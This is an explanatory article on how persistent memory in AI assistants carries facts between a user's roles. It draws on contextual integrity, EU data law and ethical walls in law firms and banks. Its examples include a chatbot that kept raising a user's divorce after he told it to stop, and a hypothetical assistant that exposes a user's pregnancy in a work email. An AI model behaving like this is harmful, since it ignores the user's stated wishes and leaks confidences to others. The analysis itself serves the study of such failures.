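# Information barriers between roles in AI assistants with persistent memory

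## How memory carries facts from one role to another

The language model inside an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is stateless, so on its own it begins each conversation with no information from earlier ones. Since 2024, the companies behind the main assistants have added persistent memory, which stores information about a user and brings it back in later conversations. In the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) credits memory with turning a text generator into an agent that adapts. Memory also saves users from repeating information, such as a gluten allergy when they ask for a recipe.

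One person may use the same assistant for help with family life, advice at work and professional tasks. Each of these is a role, meaning a capacity in which the assistant serves the user. Each role has its own purpose and its own people who are owed duties, such as children, an employer or clients. An information barrier is any rule or mechanism that stops an assistant from using or disclosing in one role what it learned in another. Whether an assistant needs such barriers, and where they could be placed, depends on how its memory works.

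### From a conversation to an answer

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numerical parameters that the developer sets during training. Telling an assistant something almost never changes these weights, as Loomba and Leong explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (2026), a guide from the law firm ZwillGen. The model works from the model context, the text it can read while it writes one answer. That text includes the user's message, the developer's instructions and whatever else the application adds. Facts about the user stay in a memory store outside the model until the application copies some of them into the model context, which Loomba and Leong liken to a model "being handed its notes again and again".

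Some conversations are later used in training that changes the model's weights. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves that setting on. That training produces a new model for everybody, and an assistant still needs the notes to recall one user's diet.

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory in the LLM Era*, break twelve memory systems down into the same four stages: extraction, management, storage and retrieval. The model generates its answer after these stages.

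Extraction turns a conversation into stored memory. Some systems save the raw messages, while others have a language model write short facts or a summary. Users seldom ask for this. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. Only 4% of the 2,050 memory entries followed an explicit request to remember or forget something. The researchers detected requests by trigger words such as "remember" and "note that", so they will have missed some that users phrased differently, though hardly enough to change the overall finding. About 28% of the entries held personal data as the law defines it, and 35% of the participants had entries about their health.

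Memory notes can leave out the context in which a user made a remark. In *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026), simulated users mentioned, during a chat about something like organising a garage, that they get anxious and are hopeless with numbers and forms. Five models then wrote their own memory notes. One note began "The user gets anxious easily and finds numbers and forms difficult" and did not mention the garage. It recorded a passing remark as a general trait, which the assistant could then use in any role.

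During management, the system merges overlapping entries, replaces outdated ones and removes those that look useless. This can also introduce mistakes. In an example from Loomba and Leong, a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery to suit a friend who loves sponge cake, and the system concludes that the user no longer has the allergy. The entries are stored in something close to an ordinary database, which a company can search, correct and delete from in a way that it cannot with a model's weights.

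When the user writes again, the system has to choose which memory entries to retrieve. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) describes a common method, which scores every entry by its similarity to the new question and takes the top few. The system usually measures similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have related meanings. These scores reflect how closely an entry matches the topic, but not whether it is appropriate to use. *HUSH-Bench* (2026), a test of how assistants use sensitive personal history, includes a case in which a user asks for ideas for a quiet outing alone. Two of the three memory systems in the example returned entries that were relevant to outings but also mentioned a family conflict, a bereavement and the mother's house. Four different models then received such memories, and all four worked personal history into their suggestions.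 The example shows that a search for relevant facts can also retrieve private ones from the same entries, though one selected case cannot show how often this happens.

The application then adds the selected entries to the question, and the model uses both to write its answer. Memory reaches the model only through its context, so an entry left out of the context cannot affect the answer.

An assistant can also save a remembered fact again after mentioning it in a new context. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) ran simulated users through 80 sessions each with a support agent that summarised every session into its memory. The agent was instructed to record only what the user said, but its summaries also included details that it had brought up itself and the user had not corrected. A family matter that the assistant mentions in a work chat can therefore be stored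 again as part of a conversation about work.

### Saved lists, running summaries and search

Deployed assistants keep memory in three common forms, and many combine them. The oldest is a list of saved facts. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 account of its memory system, dates ChatGPT's list to April 2024 and says that the assistant added to it only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". Claude now works similarly, with less prompting. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes short files, each on one topic, that the assistant writes during the chat. Each item on such a list stands alone, so a user can read it, and a system could in principle label it with the role it came from.

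A running summary is harder to separate into parts. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also had a background process that reads many chats, writes a general summary of the user and updates it over time. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reports that he got ChatGPT to print his. It put his database work, cooking, home town and fondness for pelicans into one text, which the application added to the model context of every new chat. Before he found the summary, he had asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume, and the picture included a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives. When he asked why, part of ChatGPT's answer was that he had mentioned being there. Models' explanations of their own output are unreliable, but the summary did include the town.

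Search over past chats leaves the old conversations in place and looks through them when needed. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that users can ask what they previously discussed on a subject, and that the search then appears as a visible step in the conversation. Little from the old chats enters the model's context until a search retrieves it. The search may retrieve a passage from the original chat, with more detail than a list of saved facts would include.

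When a user has several roles, the way an assistant stores and retrieves memories affects how facts move between them. A list of saved facts can bring a single fact into the wrong conversation. A summary already combines facts from different roles before the conversation starts. A search can return facts from the wrong role when the query is ambiguous, since a question about "my plans for the spring" will match a holiday, a reorganisation and a due date equally well.

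### The Del Rosario case

Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer and part-time city-council member in a small Utah town, used a chatbot for tasks including meal planning and scheduling. Along the way, it learned that he had a wife and three children. The *Wall Street Journal* reported his story in a May 2026 article, which the *Hindustan Times* ran as *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*. Dupré, in *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?*, identifies the chatbot as ChatGPT.

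One user told a chatbot that he and his wife had separated, because he was planning a trip and did not want her included. When he later asked for help with his schedule, the chatbot suggested that he might be taking on too much because of the divorce. When he complained about a frustrating day at work, it attributed his stress to the divorce. He told it to stop bringing the subject up, but he said it "wouldn't let go of it". The chatbot also took his diet into account when recommending restaurants for a holiday when he did not intend to diet.

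The case rests on one man's recollection, and nobody else learned anything from the chatbot's remarks. The problem was that the chatbot used a fact he had supplied for one purpose to explain everything. He created his own information barrier by using separate chatbots for separate parts of his life and an anonymous mode for anything sensitive. He still wanted an assistant with memory. He liked it when the chatbot remembered that his children needed car seats on a road trip, and after his mother's death, the divorce and the pressures of work, he valued having all the context in one place.

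### Disclosure and influence

Del Rosario could see what was happening because the chatbot mentioned the divorce. This is disclosure, where the output states the remembered fact. Influence, where the fact changes the output without being stated, is much harder to detect. Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, gave an example in the Hindustan Times article. A user mentions money worries in passing. Weeks later the user asks for career advice, and the chatbot favours better-paid jobs over ones that might suit the person more. Every sentence of the advice may be reasonable, and the user has no way to tell that the earlier remark affected it.

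A remembered fact can shape an answer without being stated, yet visibly enough that a reader could work it out. Kaneko and colleagues count it as a presupposition when an agent tailors its reply in a way that fits only some kinds of user. For example, if an assistant suggests meal times to suit changing shifts, it doesn't state that the user works shifts, but anyone who reads the reply can guess. A ban on naming the fact would therefore stop explicit disclosure but leave much of the fact's influence in place.

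Memory can also influence an assistant's answers without revealing anything confidential. The Columbia Journalism Review describes research at MIT and Penn State in which chatbots with memory mirrored users' political views back to them, even in the slant of a news update. The study involved only thirty-eight people. A search for leaked facts would not detect this effect, because the opinions were the users' own.

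### Maya's five facts

Suppose that Maya, an accountant, uses one assistant for everything. It plans her family's meals, answers her questions about health, drafts her emails to colleagues and helps with her clients' accounts. After some months its memory store holds these five facts, among many others:

1. She prefers short answers.
2. She is pregnant and has told only her husband.
3. Her employer plans to close her team, which is confidential.
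4. A client is about to become insolvent, and her brother supplies that client.
5. A new medicine makes her drowsy, and her job includes long drives.

Maya's preference for short answers could cause problems in some roles, even though it seems like the one item that every role could share. Cahyono tested five models, mostly smaller ones, on 100 everyday decisions, with and without a saved line that the user "prefers short, simple answers". With the line in memory, all five left out critical information more often, and most of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Short answers can still include such information, as one model kept a vital safety warning in an answer of 23 words. But a preference that Maya stated while drafting emails could lead the assistant to leave out the sentence about driving when she asks about her medicine.

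Maya's profession has rules that cover what she knows about the client's insolvency. ICAEW, the body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, requires members to be alert to inadvertent disclosure, particularly to close family. Its code also forbids them to use confidential information for a third party's advantage. Suppose Maya's brother asks her to look over his business plan, and she passes it to the assistant. If the assistant writes that his customer is about to fail, it discloses confidential information. If it only advises him to ask this one customer for payment in advance, he still benefits from that information without being told it. Similarly, the planned closure of her team could make the assistant cautious when Maya asks about a larger mortgage.

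At work, Maya asks the assistant to plan her client visits for the next six months and write an email to her team. The assistant schedules all the visits before spring and writes that this will clear her calendar ahead of her maternity leave. In a hurry, she sends the email, and her colleagues learn what she had told only her husband. This is an example of leakage, in which a fact from one role appears in or affects another role where it does not belong. Leaving out the words "maternity leave" might not have prevented it, because her colleagues could still have wondered why she had no visits planned from April.

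Before drawing up the plan, the assistant could also have helped Maya by reminding her, in the chat that only she reads, that her new medicine makes her drowsy and that two of the visits involve a drive of several hours. She had not thought of the medicine because she was thinking about clients. The assistant could then have offered to look for trains.

Both facts concern Maya's health, came from private conversations, and bear on the same piece of work. A barrier that excluded every health fact from her work would have kept her pregnancy private, but it would also have blocked the warning. Without a barrier, the warning can reach her, but the email can also reach her team. Which facts learned in one role should an assistant keep from its other roles, and how could it be made to do so?

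## Deciding which facts may move: contextual integrity

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that information should flow by the norms of the setting it came from. The test is who receives a fact and on what terms, which is how the useful warning differs from the harmful email. A rule that sorted Maya's facts by subject or sensitivity would have to treat her pregnancy and her drowsiness alike.

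The theory began as a response to surveillance in public places. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argued that the leading accounts of privacy gave poor answers about closed-circuit cameras and shopper cards. If privacy protects only secrets, a street camera doesn't invade the privacy of the people who walk past it. She drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who divides society into "spheres of justice", each with its own rules for distributing goods. Nissenbaum argued that each setting also has rules for distributing information.

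In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum (2010) describes privacy as a right to live in a world that mostly meets our expectations about the flow of personal information. On this view, a patient can tell a doctor even intimate details of an illness without losing privacy, but the doctor violates the patient's privacy by repeating them to the patient's employer.

### The five parameters of a flow

A norm about information has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information is shared). When Maya told her husband that she was pregnant, she was both sender and subject. He received the news as her spouse, on the condition that he keep it confidential. The email to her team shared the same type of information about the same subject, but the recipients were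 colleagues and the condition of confidentiality no longer applied.

The transmission principle is the least familiar of these. Examples include consent, need, legal compulsion, sale and reciprocity. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) uses the street camera to show why the principle matters. Two people who pass in the street can see each other, but people on film cannot see who is watching them. Defenders of the camera miss this difference when they argue that any passer-by could see the same people.

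Senders, recipients and subjects also take part in a particular capacity, such as patient, teacher or friend. Maya might tell a colleague who is also a close friend about the pregnancy over dinner. The friend would still be the wrong recipient for the news in a team email, which she would receive as a colleague.

Nissenbaum holds that a description of a flow is ambiguous unless it gives all five values. The question "May the assistant use health facts at work?" is ambiguous because it includes a type of information and a setting but no recipient. Once we know who will read the output, the answer is different for each of Maya's two health facts.

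### Testing a new practice against custom

New technology often creates flows that no existing norm fits. Nissenbaum sets out a nine-step procedure for judging them, which starts by comparing the new practice with custom. The evaluator describes the flows, identifies the setting and the people involved, and looks for the norms already in force. A change in the actors, the type of information or the transmission principle counts as a prima facie violation, meaning one that stands unless someone can justify it.

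In the rest of the procedure, the evaluator assesses possible justifications. In Nissenbaum's later account, this means considering who gains and who loses, what happens to values such as fairness and political freedom, and whether the practice serves the purposes of the setting. Those purposes can count against the individual, as when doctors report certain diseases to public health officials. The reports depart from strict patient confidentiality but serve the aims of health care. The same aims explain why confidentiality is the norm, since patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and that of others.

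Maya's warning about her medicine would need this kind of justification. In the past, a secretary might have planned her client visits without knowing about her prescriptions, so an assistant that uses the medicine in work planning breaks with custom. But the warning benefits Maya and other people on the road, and nobody else learns about the medicine. Helping patients take medicines safely is also one of the purposes of health care. The warning is therefore justified, but the email is not, because it takes away Maya's choice of when to tell her employer and does little for her colleagues. If she came to expect such emails, she might also stop asking the assistant about her health.

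Nissenbaum herself calls the comparison with custom, taken alone, "inherently conservative". She defends a presumption in favour of custom, arguing that old norms usually reflect a settlement between many interests, but concedes that critics may find this naive, since powerful people shape customs to suit themselves. If managers in Maya's office expect to hear of a pregnancy before they hand out long projects, that expectation is an entrenched norm. Telling her manager would then pass the comparison with custom, and only the evaluation of interests and values could count against it. Diamantis's *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* cites Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, who argue that an analysis based on norms can miss the particular concerns of vulnerable people.

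AI assistants are also too new to have settled norms of their own. The method, as Diamantis describes it, is then to look for an older setting that resembles the new one. Internet search engines, for example, were compared to public libraries. For an assistant with several roles, the choice of comparison largely determines which facts may move between them. An assistant that is like a secretary should keep Maya's private life out of office correspondence, while one that is like her private notebook can hold everything in one place, because only she will read it.

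Diamantis, a law professor, expects companies to benefit from this freedom if courts adopt the theory, because they can afford to argue for the comparison that suits them and they appear in such cases repeatedly. An assistant's provider could argue that combining all the facts about a user advances the user's own goals, which is the sort of justification the theory allows. Diamantis's prediction is about judges, and he does not claim that any rival theory would do better. But it also applies to product design, because the company that builds the memory decides what it should resemble.

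Nissenbaum had already considered practices with no clear precedent. For these, she proposes that the evaluator map the five parameters and then go straight to interests, values and purposes. This allows the theory to deal with AI assistants but leaves more to the evaluator's judgement. Diamantis cites three other critics, Michael Birnhack, Alexandra Prégent and James Rule, who object that the theory is too ambiguous to yield definite results. The objection is weaker for clear cases like Maya's email, which almost any evaluator would reject.

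### Norms written as logic

Some of the theory is precise enough for a computer to check. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2006) uses temporal logic, which can refer to past and future events, to express norms about transmitting personal information. A positive norm permits a transmission if some condition holds, while a negative norm forbids it unless some condition holds.

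Datta and a different group of colleagues later explained how the norms combine. According to Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, a transmission is acceptable when it satisfies at least one of the positive norms that apply to it and all of the negative ones. If P stands for the condition in a positive norm and N for the condition in a negative norm, then:

permitted = (P₁ or P₂ or …) and (N₁ and N₂ and …)

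For Maya's email, P₁ could be that colleagues need to know the dates of her visits, and N₁ could be that she has already agreed to any mention of her health. The email meets P₁ but fails N₁, so the formula blocks it. The logic has to refer to the past to express N₁, because Maya must have agreed before the email is sent.

Datta and colleagues used this approach to formalise two entire US privacy laws, one on health records and one on financial information. They found that some of the conditions had no mechanical test. For example, a hospital may disclose a record for treatment, but a person may have to decide whether treatment was the purpose. Their system therefore checks what it can and leaves the rest to human auditors. This is a serious limit for Maya's assistant, whose roles differ mainly in purpose. A person or a model would have to work out which role the assistant was serving before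 a formula could enforce a barrier between roles.

### Maya's facts against her roles

We can use the theory to sort Maya's five facts once each role has a specific recipient. The judgements below follow the accountants' code where it applies, and otherwise the ordinary expectations of an office and a family. The last column covers cases where the assistant uses a fact outside the role in which it learned it and only Maya reads the answer.

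| Fact | Family: a message to her brother | Workplace: an email to her team | Clients: a letter to another client | Any role: a chat that only Maya reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers short answers | Appropriate | Appropriate | Appropriate | Disputed: brevity may remove a safety warning |
| She is pregnant and has told only her husband | Inappropriate until she tells him | Inappropriate until she announces it | Inappropriate | Disputed: useful for planning, unwelcome if it colours every answer |
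| Her employer plans to close her team | Inappropriate | Inappropriate | Inappropriate | Disputed: advice on her mortgage would draw on her employer's secret |
| A client is about to become insolvent | Inappropriate | Disputed: colleagues who work on that client's accounts may need to know | Inappropriate | Inappropriate when she is helping her brother |
| Her medicine makes her drowsy | Disputed: it matters if she offers to drive his children | Disputed: her employer may have a claim to know, but her team may not | Inappropriate | Appropriate: it warns her about the long drives |

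Other people would fill in some of these cells differently. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on the theory, faced the same disagreement. It had a language model judge whether a fact belonged in a task from the points of view of someone who guards privacy strictly, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned, and kept a label only where all three agreed. This produces a test of clear violations, but a deployed assistant also has to handle the disputed cases.

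A survey could show what most people would accept, but majority opinion is not decisive under the theory. In *Position*, a paper on how language-model research applies contextual integrity, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) distinguish preferences from norms. Patients may dislike the rule that doctors report certain diseases, but the rule still serves public health. They argue that surveys are a useful starting point, but that somebody must then examine whether the preferences fit the purposes of the setting.

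### When only Maya reads the answer

It is not clear that any information flows when the assistant mentions Maya's pregnancy to her. Nissenbaum defines a flow as the passage of information from one party to another. Maya already knew she was pregnant, the assistant already had the fact in its memory store, and no one else is involved. The assistant could then be just an aid to her memory. Maya can't forget that she is pregnant when she plans her spring, and nobody would call that a violation of her privacy. On this view, Del Rosario had good reason to be annoyed when his chatbot kept returning to his divorce, but the problem was bad advice and tactlessness rather than a privacy violation.

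There are two ways to answer this. The first relies on the roles in which people act. In Nissenbaum's theory, norms govern flows of information between actors in particular roles, and Datta and colleagues note that the legality of a disclosure usually depends on roles, not identities. The same person may be a parent, a professor, a patient and a customer. By this reasoning, the assistant as health adviser and the assistant as work planner could count as two actors that share a memory. But Maya's life has no fixed number of roles, and if every change of purpose created a new actor, almost any act of remembering would count as a flow between actors.

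A more convincing approach is to ask how the assistant uses the information, whether or not it flows anywhere. The US health privacy law that Datta and colleagues formalised restricts the use of psychotherapy notes in this way. The therapist who wrote the notes may use them for treatment, but most other uses require the patient's authorisation, even if nobody new sees them. Datta and colleagues' logic therefore covers use as well as transmission.

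Nissenbaum has moved in the same direction, writing in 2019 that she was increasingly persuaded that the theory might need a sixth parameter for use. She was thinking of company takeovers, in which the buyer obtains the other company's data even though the law may have restricted or even forbidden the flow of data between them. Something similar happens when one assistant takes over work that Maya once divided between a doctor, a secretary and her family. Those people would have had to talk to one another to move a fact from one role to another, but the assistant can move it without talking to anyone.

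If the theory also covers use, it applies to the last column of the table and to influence that no reader could detect. Not every entry in that column needs a barrier, though. When the fact is about Maya and only she reads the answer, her interests are the main ones at stake, so her wishes should usually decide whether the assistant uses it. She would want to hear about the medicine, but, like Del Rosario, she might want the assistant to leave some other subject alone.

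### When somebody else reads it

The theory applies more clearly when the assistant writes to another person, because the fact then reaches a new recipient. Much of the research on language models concerns such cases, but Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that this research applies contextual integrity badly. They checked nine earlier works against four tenets of the theory: privacy is the appropriate flow of information, norms determine which flows are appropriate, five parameters define each flow, and the norms are open to ethical evaluation.

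Seven of the nine used all five parameters. Only one treated privacy as the appropriate flow of information, while the others measured things like leaks of sensitive data or compliance with the law. All nine replaced norms with something easier to obtain, such as statutes, survey answers or a general instruction to share as little as possible. None mentioned the ethical evaluation. The law is a poor substitute for norms because an act can be legal and still violate someone's privacy, as when a passenger photographs a stranger on a train.

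Without dismissing the earlier results, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also object that these works often treat a context as a single task, such as planning a trip, when Nissenbaum means a whole area of social life, such as health care or education. In Maya's case, her pregnancy and her medicine are both relevant to planning her client visits, so an assistant that considered only relevance to the task could put both in the email. To avoid that, it would also have to consider that her colleagues will read the email and that she has not told them.

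Newer papers still tend to define context by the task. In an August 2026 blog post, *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, Schneier quotes one that describes contextual integrity as a question of what to share "while carrying out a certain task". Mireshghallah and colleagues give the task as their example of a social context, although they at least pair each task with a recipient, such as a loan officer. A practical reason for this is that a benchmark needs fixed answers for many cases, whereas Shvartzshnaider and Duddu want researchers, governments and companies to deliberate over the norms. Experts can't meet before every email, but they could set default rules for an assistant to apply.

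### When the secret belongs to someone else

Maya learned about the insolvency because the client needed an accountant, and her employer told her about the closure in confidence. She may waive secrecy for her own pregnancy, but not for the insolvency or the closure. Telling the assistant to use everything it knows to help her brother does not remove her duty to the client. That duty covers use as well as disclosure, so it applies even when only she reads the answer.

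Contextual integrity does not fully cover these facts, because Nissenbaum's theory concerns personal information and a company's insolvency is not information about a person. The five parameters can still describe the flow, with the company as the subject, but the duty comes from Maya's profession. When Maya typed the client's details into the assistant, she may also have sent them to the technology company that runs it, which the client might not have allowed. A barrier between her roles would not prevent that disclosure.

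It is less clear whether the assistant should use the planned closure of Maya's team when she asks about a larger mortgage. Her employer can expect her to keep the plan secret, but can't reasonably expect her to borrow as if her job were safe. Advising caution in a private chat helps her do what any sensible person in her position would do, but giving the reason in the mortgage application would disclose the secret to the lender. A question about selling her employer's shares would be different, because insider-dealing law can restrict the use of confidential information as well as its disclosure.

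### Purpose limitation in European law

The purpose limitation rule in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) resembles contextual integrity. Article 5(1)(b) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. The rule covers an organisation's internal uses of data, so it applies even when no one new receives the information.

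When an organisation wants to use personal data for a new purpose that rests on neither consent nor a specific law, Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists factors it must consider in judging whether that purpose is compatible with the original one. These include the link between the two purposes, the context in which the data was collected, the nature of the data and the possible consequences for the person. Context also entered US policy in 2012, when the Obama White House published a Privacy Bill of Rights that included a principle of respect for context. Nissenbaum discusses this principle in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*.

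The GDPR and contextual integrity differ on where purposes come from. In Nissenbaum's theory, they come from the setting, so health care has its aims whatever a company writes in its terms of service. Under the GDPR, the organisation that controls the processing states its own purposes, within legal limits. The provider of Maya's assistant might state that it stores memories to personalise all her conversations. It could then argue that using her health questions to plan her work is part of the original purpose. Someone could challenge that purpose as too broad to be "specified", but the regulation does not list the roles an assistant must keep apart. It also protects only information about people, so a corporate client's insolvency would generally fall outside it.

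Article 5(2) of the EU's Digital Markets Act separates services rather than purposes. It applies to gatekeepers, the large platform companies designated by the European Commission under the act. Without the user's consent, a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from a designated platform service with data from its other services, or use data from that service in other services it provides separately. It must offer the user a specific choice, and if the user refuses, it may not ask again for the same purpose within a year.

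This could matter if a gatekeeper's assistant drew on Maya's search history or her activity on a social network. It would not help with the email about her client visits, because the assistant learned of her pregnancy in one chat and used it in another within the same service.

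## Ethical walls in law firms and banks, and how far the comparison holds

Law firms, accountancy firms and banks use ethical walls, which are information barriers between people in the same firm, to keep secrets apart. Lawyers also call them screens, and older sources call them Chinese walls. Judges and regulators have had decades to learn when these walls work, and economists have searched bank trading records for leaks. Maya's assistant has a similar problem, but it has no separate people to put on either side of a wall.

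### Secrecy for one client, full effort for another

A professional adviser owes every client both secrecy and the benefit of what the adviser knows, and these duties can conflict when there are two clients. *Chinese Walls of the Mind*, a Mondaq essay on English law, describes the Bermudan case *Kelly v Cooper*. An estate agent was selling two neighbouring beachside properties for different owners, and Ross Perot wanted to buy both. One owner sued the agent for not telling him about the other sale, because knowing about it might have helped him negotiate a higher price. He lost because the judges reasoned that anyone who hires an estate agent knows the agent also works for other sellers, and so accepts that the agent will keep those sellers' secrets.

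Lawyers get less latitude. Most US states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Under *Rule 1.10. Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* (New Hampshire Judicial Branch), a lawyer may not knowingly represent a client whom any colleague in the firm, practising alone, would have to refuse. The main exception is for conflicts that arise from a colleague's personal interests. This is imputation, in which the law attributes one member's knowledge and duties to all the others. *Highly Contagious*, from the North Carolina State Bar, describes a firm as "essentially one lawyer" for the duty of loyalty. The rule applies whatever the firm's size. *Mid engagement conflicts lateral hires firm mergers* (Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly, 2020) gives the example of a partner in San Francisco whose conflict also binds her partners in Boston and Miami.

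If one lawyer's conflict of interest always applied to the whole firm, lawyers would find it hard to change jobs, because a firm could lose existing clients by hiring them. Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* (2023), the affected client may waive the conflict, and a firm may screen off a new lawyer who brings a conflict from a previous firm. According to *Professional Counsel Lateral Hire*, a guide from the insurer CNA, the firm must set up the screen in time, give the new lawyer no share of the fee and notify the affected clients in writing.

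This exception covers a secret that one new hire learned before joining, which the firm can contain by isolating that person. If a firm's own lawyers learned the secrets of two opposed clients, the firm generally needs the clients' consent because a screen alone is not enough. An assistant is more like this second firm because it collected all of Maya's facts itself.

### The parts of a wall

Model Rule 1.0(k), which the Downey Law Group quotes in *Ethics Screens* (2011), defines screening as the isolation of a lawyer from "any participation" in a matter. The procedures must be timely and "reasonably adequate under the circumstances" to protect the information. Timing matters because screening cannot undo a disclosure already made to colleagues. In practice, the firm gives the matter to other staff and keeps the files away from the screened lawyer. Dietrich (2025), in an ethics column for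 Wisconsin lawyers, recommends locked filing cabinets and clear barriers to sharing electronic information.

A wall between people also depends on promises. Under the State Bar of California's *Terminology (Rule 1.0.1)*, the screened lawyer must acknowledge the duty not to discuss the matter, and colleagues working on it must be told promptly about the screen. A written undertaking from the lawyer may also be appropriate. Firms can log who opens which file to check later whether anyone broke the promise.

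Banks add a compliance office that sees both sides of the wall and approves any crossing. Section 15(g) of the US Securities Exchange Act requires brokers and dealers to establish, maintain and enforce written policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of important information that is not yet public. The act leaves the details to each firm, and most compliance offices keep two lists. The watch list names companies the bank has inside information about. Compliance staff use it to look for suspicious trades, and traders do not see it. The restricted list goes to traders and analysts, who must stop or limit their dealings in the companies on it. This restriction itself reveals some information, because a trader who sees a new name on the list can guess that something is about to happen to that company.

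Some walls in banks protect judgement more than secrets. In 2003, ten large investment firms reached the Global Analyst Research Settlement with US regulators, who accused them of letting investment bankers influence their research analysts. Favourable research helped the bankers win fee-paying business from companies. The firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion in total, separate the two departments physically, remove research budgets from the bankers' control and stop analysts from joining sales pitches. Investors who read a favourable report could not see the pressure behind it, just as a user who reads an assistant's career advice cannot see that an old remark about money affected it.

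### Why KPMG's wall failed

The leading English case on ethical walls arose from a dispute in Brunei's royal family. Prince Jefri Bolkiah, the Sultan's youngest brother, had chaired the Brunei Investment Agency, which managed the government's wealth, for many years. The accountancy firm KPMG had audited the agency since 1983. Between 1996 and 1998, KPMG's forensic accountants also helped the prince with a major personal lawsuit. They interviewed witnesses, drafted subpoenas and learned what he owned, where it was and which companies he held it through. KPMG assigned 168 staff to the work and earned about £4.6 million from it.

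The prince lost his brother's favour in March 1998. That summer, the agency asked KPMG to trace large sums that had left its funds and to help recover them. KPMG could see that the work was at least partly against the prince's interests, but accepted it without telling him. It named the new work Project Gemma and set up an ethical wall inside the forensic accounting department.

KPMG's precautions were substantial. Nobody who held confidential information from Project Lucy could join Project Gemma. The London team worked in a restricted room in a separate building and used separate file servers. KPMG deleted the electronic records of Project Lucy from its own servers, and its solicitors held the paper ones. Everyone on the new project swore that they had no confidential information from the prince. The solicitors then tried to contact everyone who had worked for him. They reached 146 people,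 who confirmed that they had not discussed confidential matters outside the team, but could not trace 23 others who had left the firm.

The House of Lords still stopped the project in *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998). The Court of Appeal had sided with KPMG, as O'Hanlon (1999) reported in *Tuesday Law Report*. Under the controlling authority, a 1912 case, the question was whether there was a significant risk of disclosure or misuse. Lord Millett, who gave the main judgment, thought this test unfair to a former client, who had never agreed to run any avoidable risk. Under his own test, a court should intervene unless satisfied that there is no risk of disclosure, though the risk must be "a real one, and not merely fanciful or theoretical".

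Once the former client shows that the firm holds relevant secrets and is acting for an opponent, the firm must prove that those secrets are safe. Lord Millett's starting point was that "unless special measures are taken, information moves within a firm". Lord Hope's practical reason for caution was that, after a leak, it may be very difficult to prove how the information got out, who received it and what harm followed.

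KPMG had taken special measures, but only for one job and within one department. Its teams kept changing, so staff could move in from other projects and back again, working with former colleagues each time. The evidence that the wall worked was mostly sworn statements from the staff themselves. *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (CMS Law-Now, 1999) reports that Lord Millett contrasted this with financial firms, where good practice requires standing arrangements between separate departments. He held that an effective wall had to be "an established part of the organisational structure of the firm". The ruling alarmed accountants. *Big Five* (Accountancy Age, 1999) mentions separate dining areas for staff and quotes a City lawyer who expected it to be very difficult to set up any wall within a single department.

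A few months later, the England and Wales High Court did accept an improvised wall, in *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (1999). The accountancy firm Robson Rhodes had been helping 659 investors in a Lloyd's insurance syndicate to sue the syndicate's auditors when it announced that it planned to merge with those auditors. The investors argued that an improvised wall could never be good enough after the KPMG case. Mr Justice Laddie disagreed. He took Lord Millett to mean only that established walls are more likely to work, and he considered the crucial question to be "will the barriers work?"

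Mr Justice Laddie let the merger go ahead under strict conditions. Three accountants who had worked for the investors were still at the firm. Until the investors' lawsuits ended, those three could not share premises or have professional contact with anyone involved in the audits or the lawsuits. Robson Rhodes had to delete its electronic records, including backups, except one copy on floppy disks at its solicitors' offices, and the investors could send in an independent auditor to check. The judge refused to ban social contact because he thought the risk of a leak at a party was fanciful once the other measures were in place.

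Robson Rhodes could delete a computer file, and an outsider could confirm that it was gone. But nobody could delete what the three accountants remembered, so the judge had to keep them in another building.

### Evidence of leaks inside banks

Judges have to decide in advance whether an ethical wall will work. Finding out whether walls work in daily business is harder, because outsiders cannot listen to conversations inside a bank. *Know Your Customer* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, 2026) instead looks for evidence of leaks in German banks' trades. A bank that lends to a company often hears early about its troubles and plans. European Union law forbids the bank to trade on that information, but lets it trade the company's shares for its own profit if ethical walls keep the information from its traders. If the walls work, the bank should trade its borrowers' shares no more profitably than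 its general expertise allows.

The researchers combined Germany's register of loans with the financial supervisor's record of every trade by institutions with a German banking licence. They analysed about 168 million trades around 39,994 corporate events. They first looked at companies for which a bank was the largest lender or provided at least a quarter of the loans. The bank's trades in those companies' shares earned 4.5 to 6.1% a year more than its other trades.

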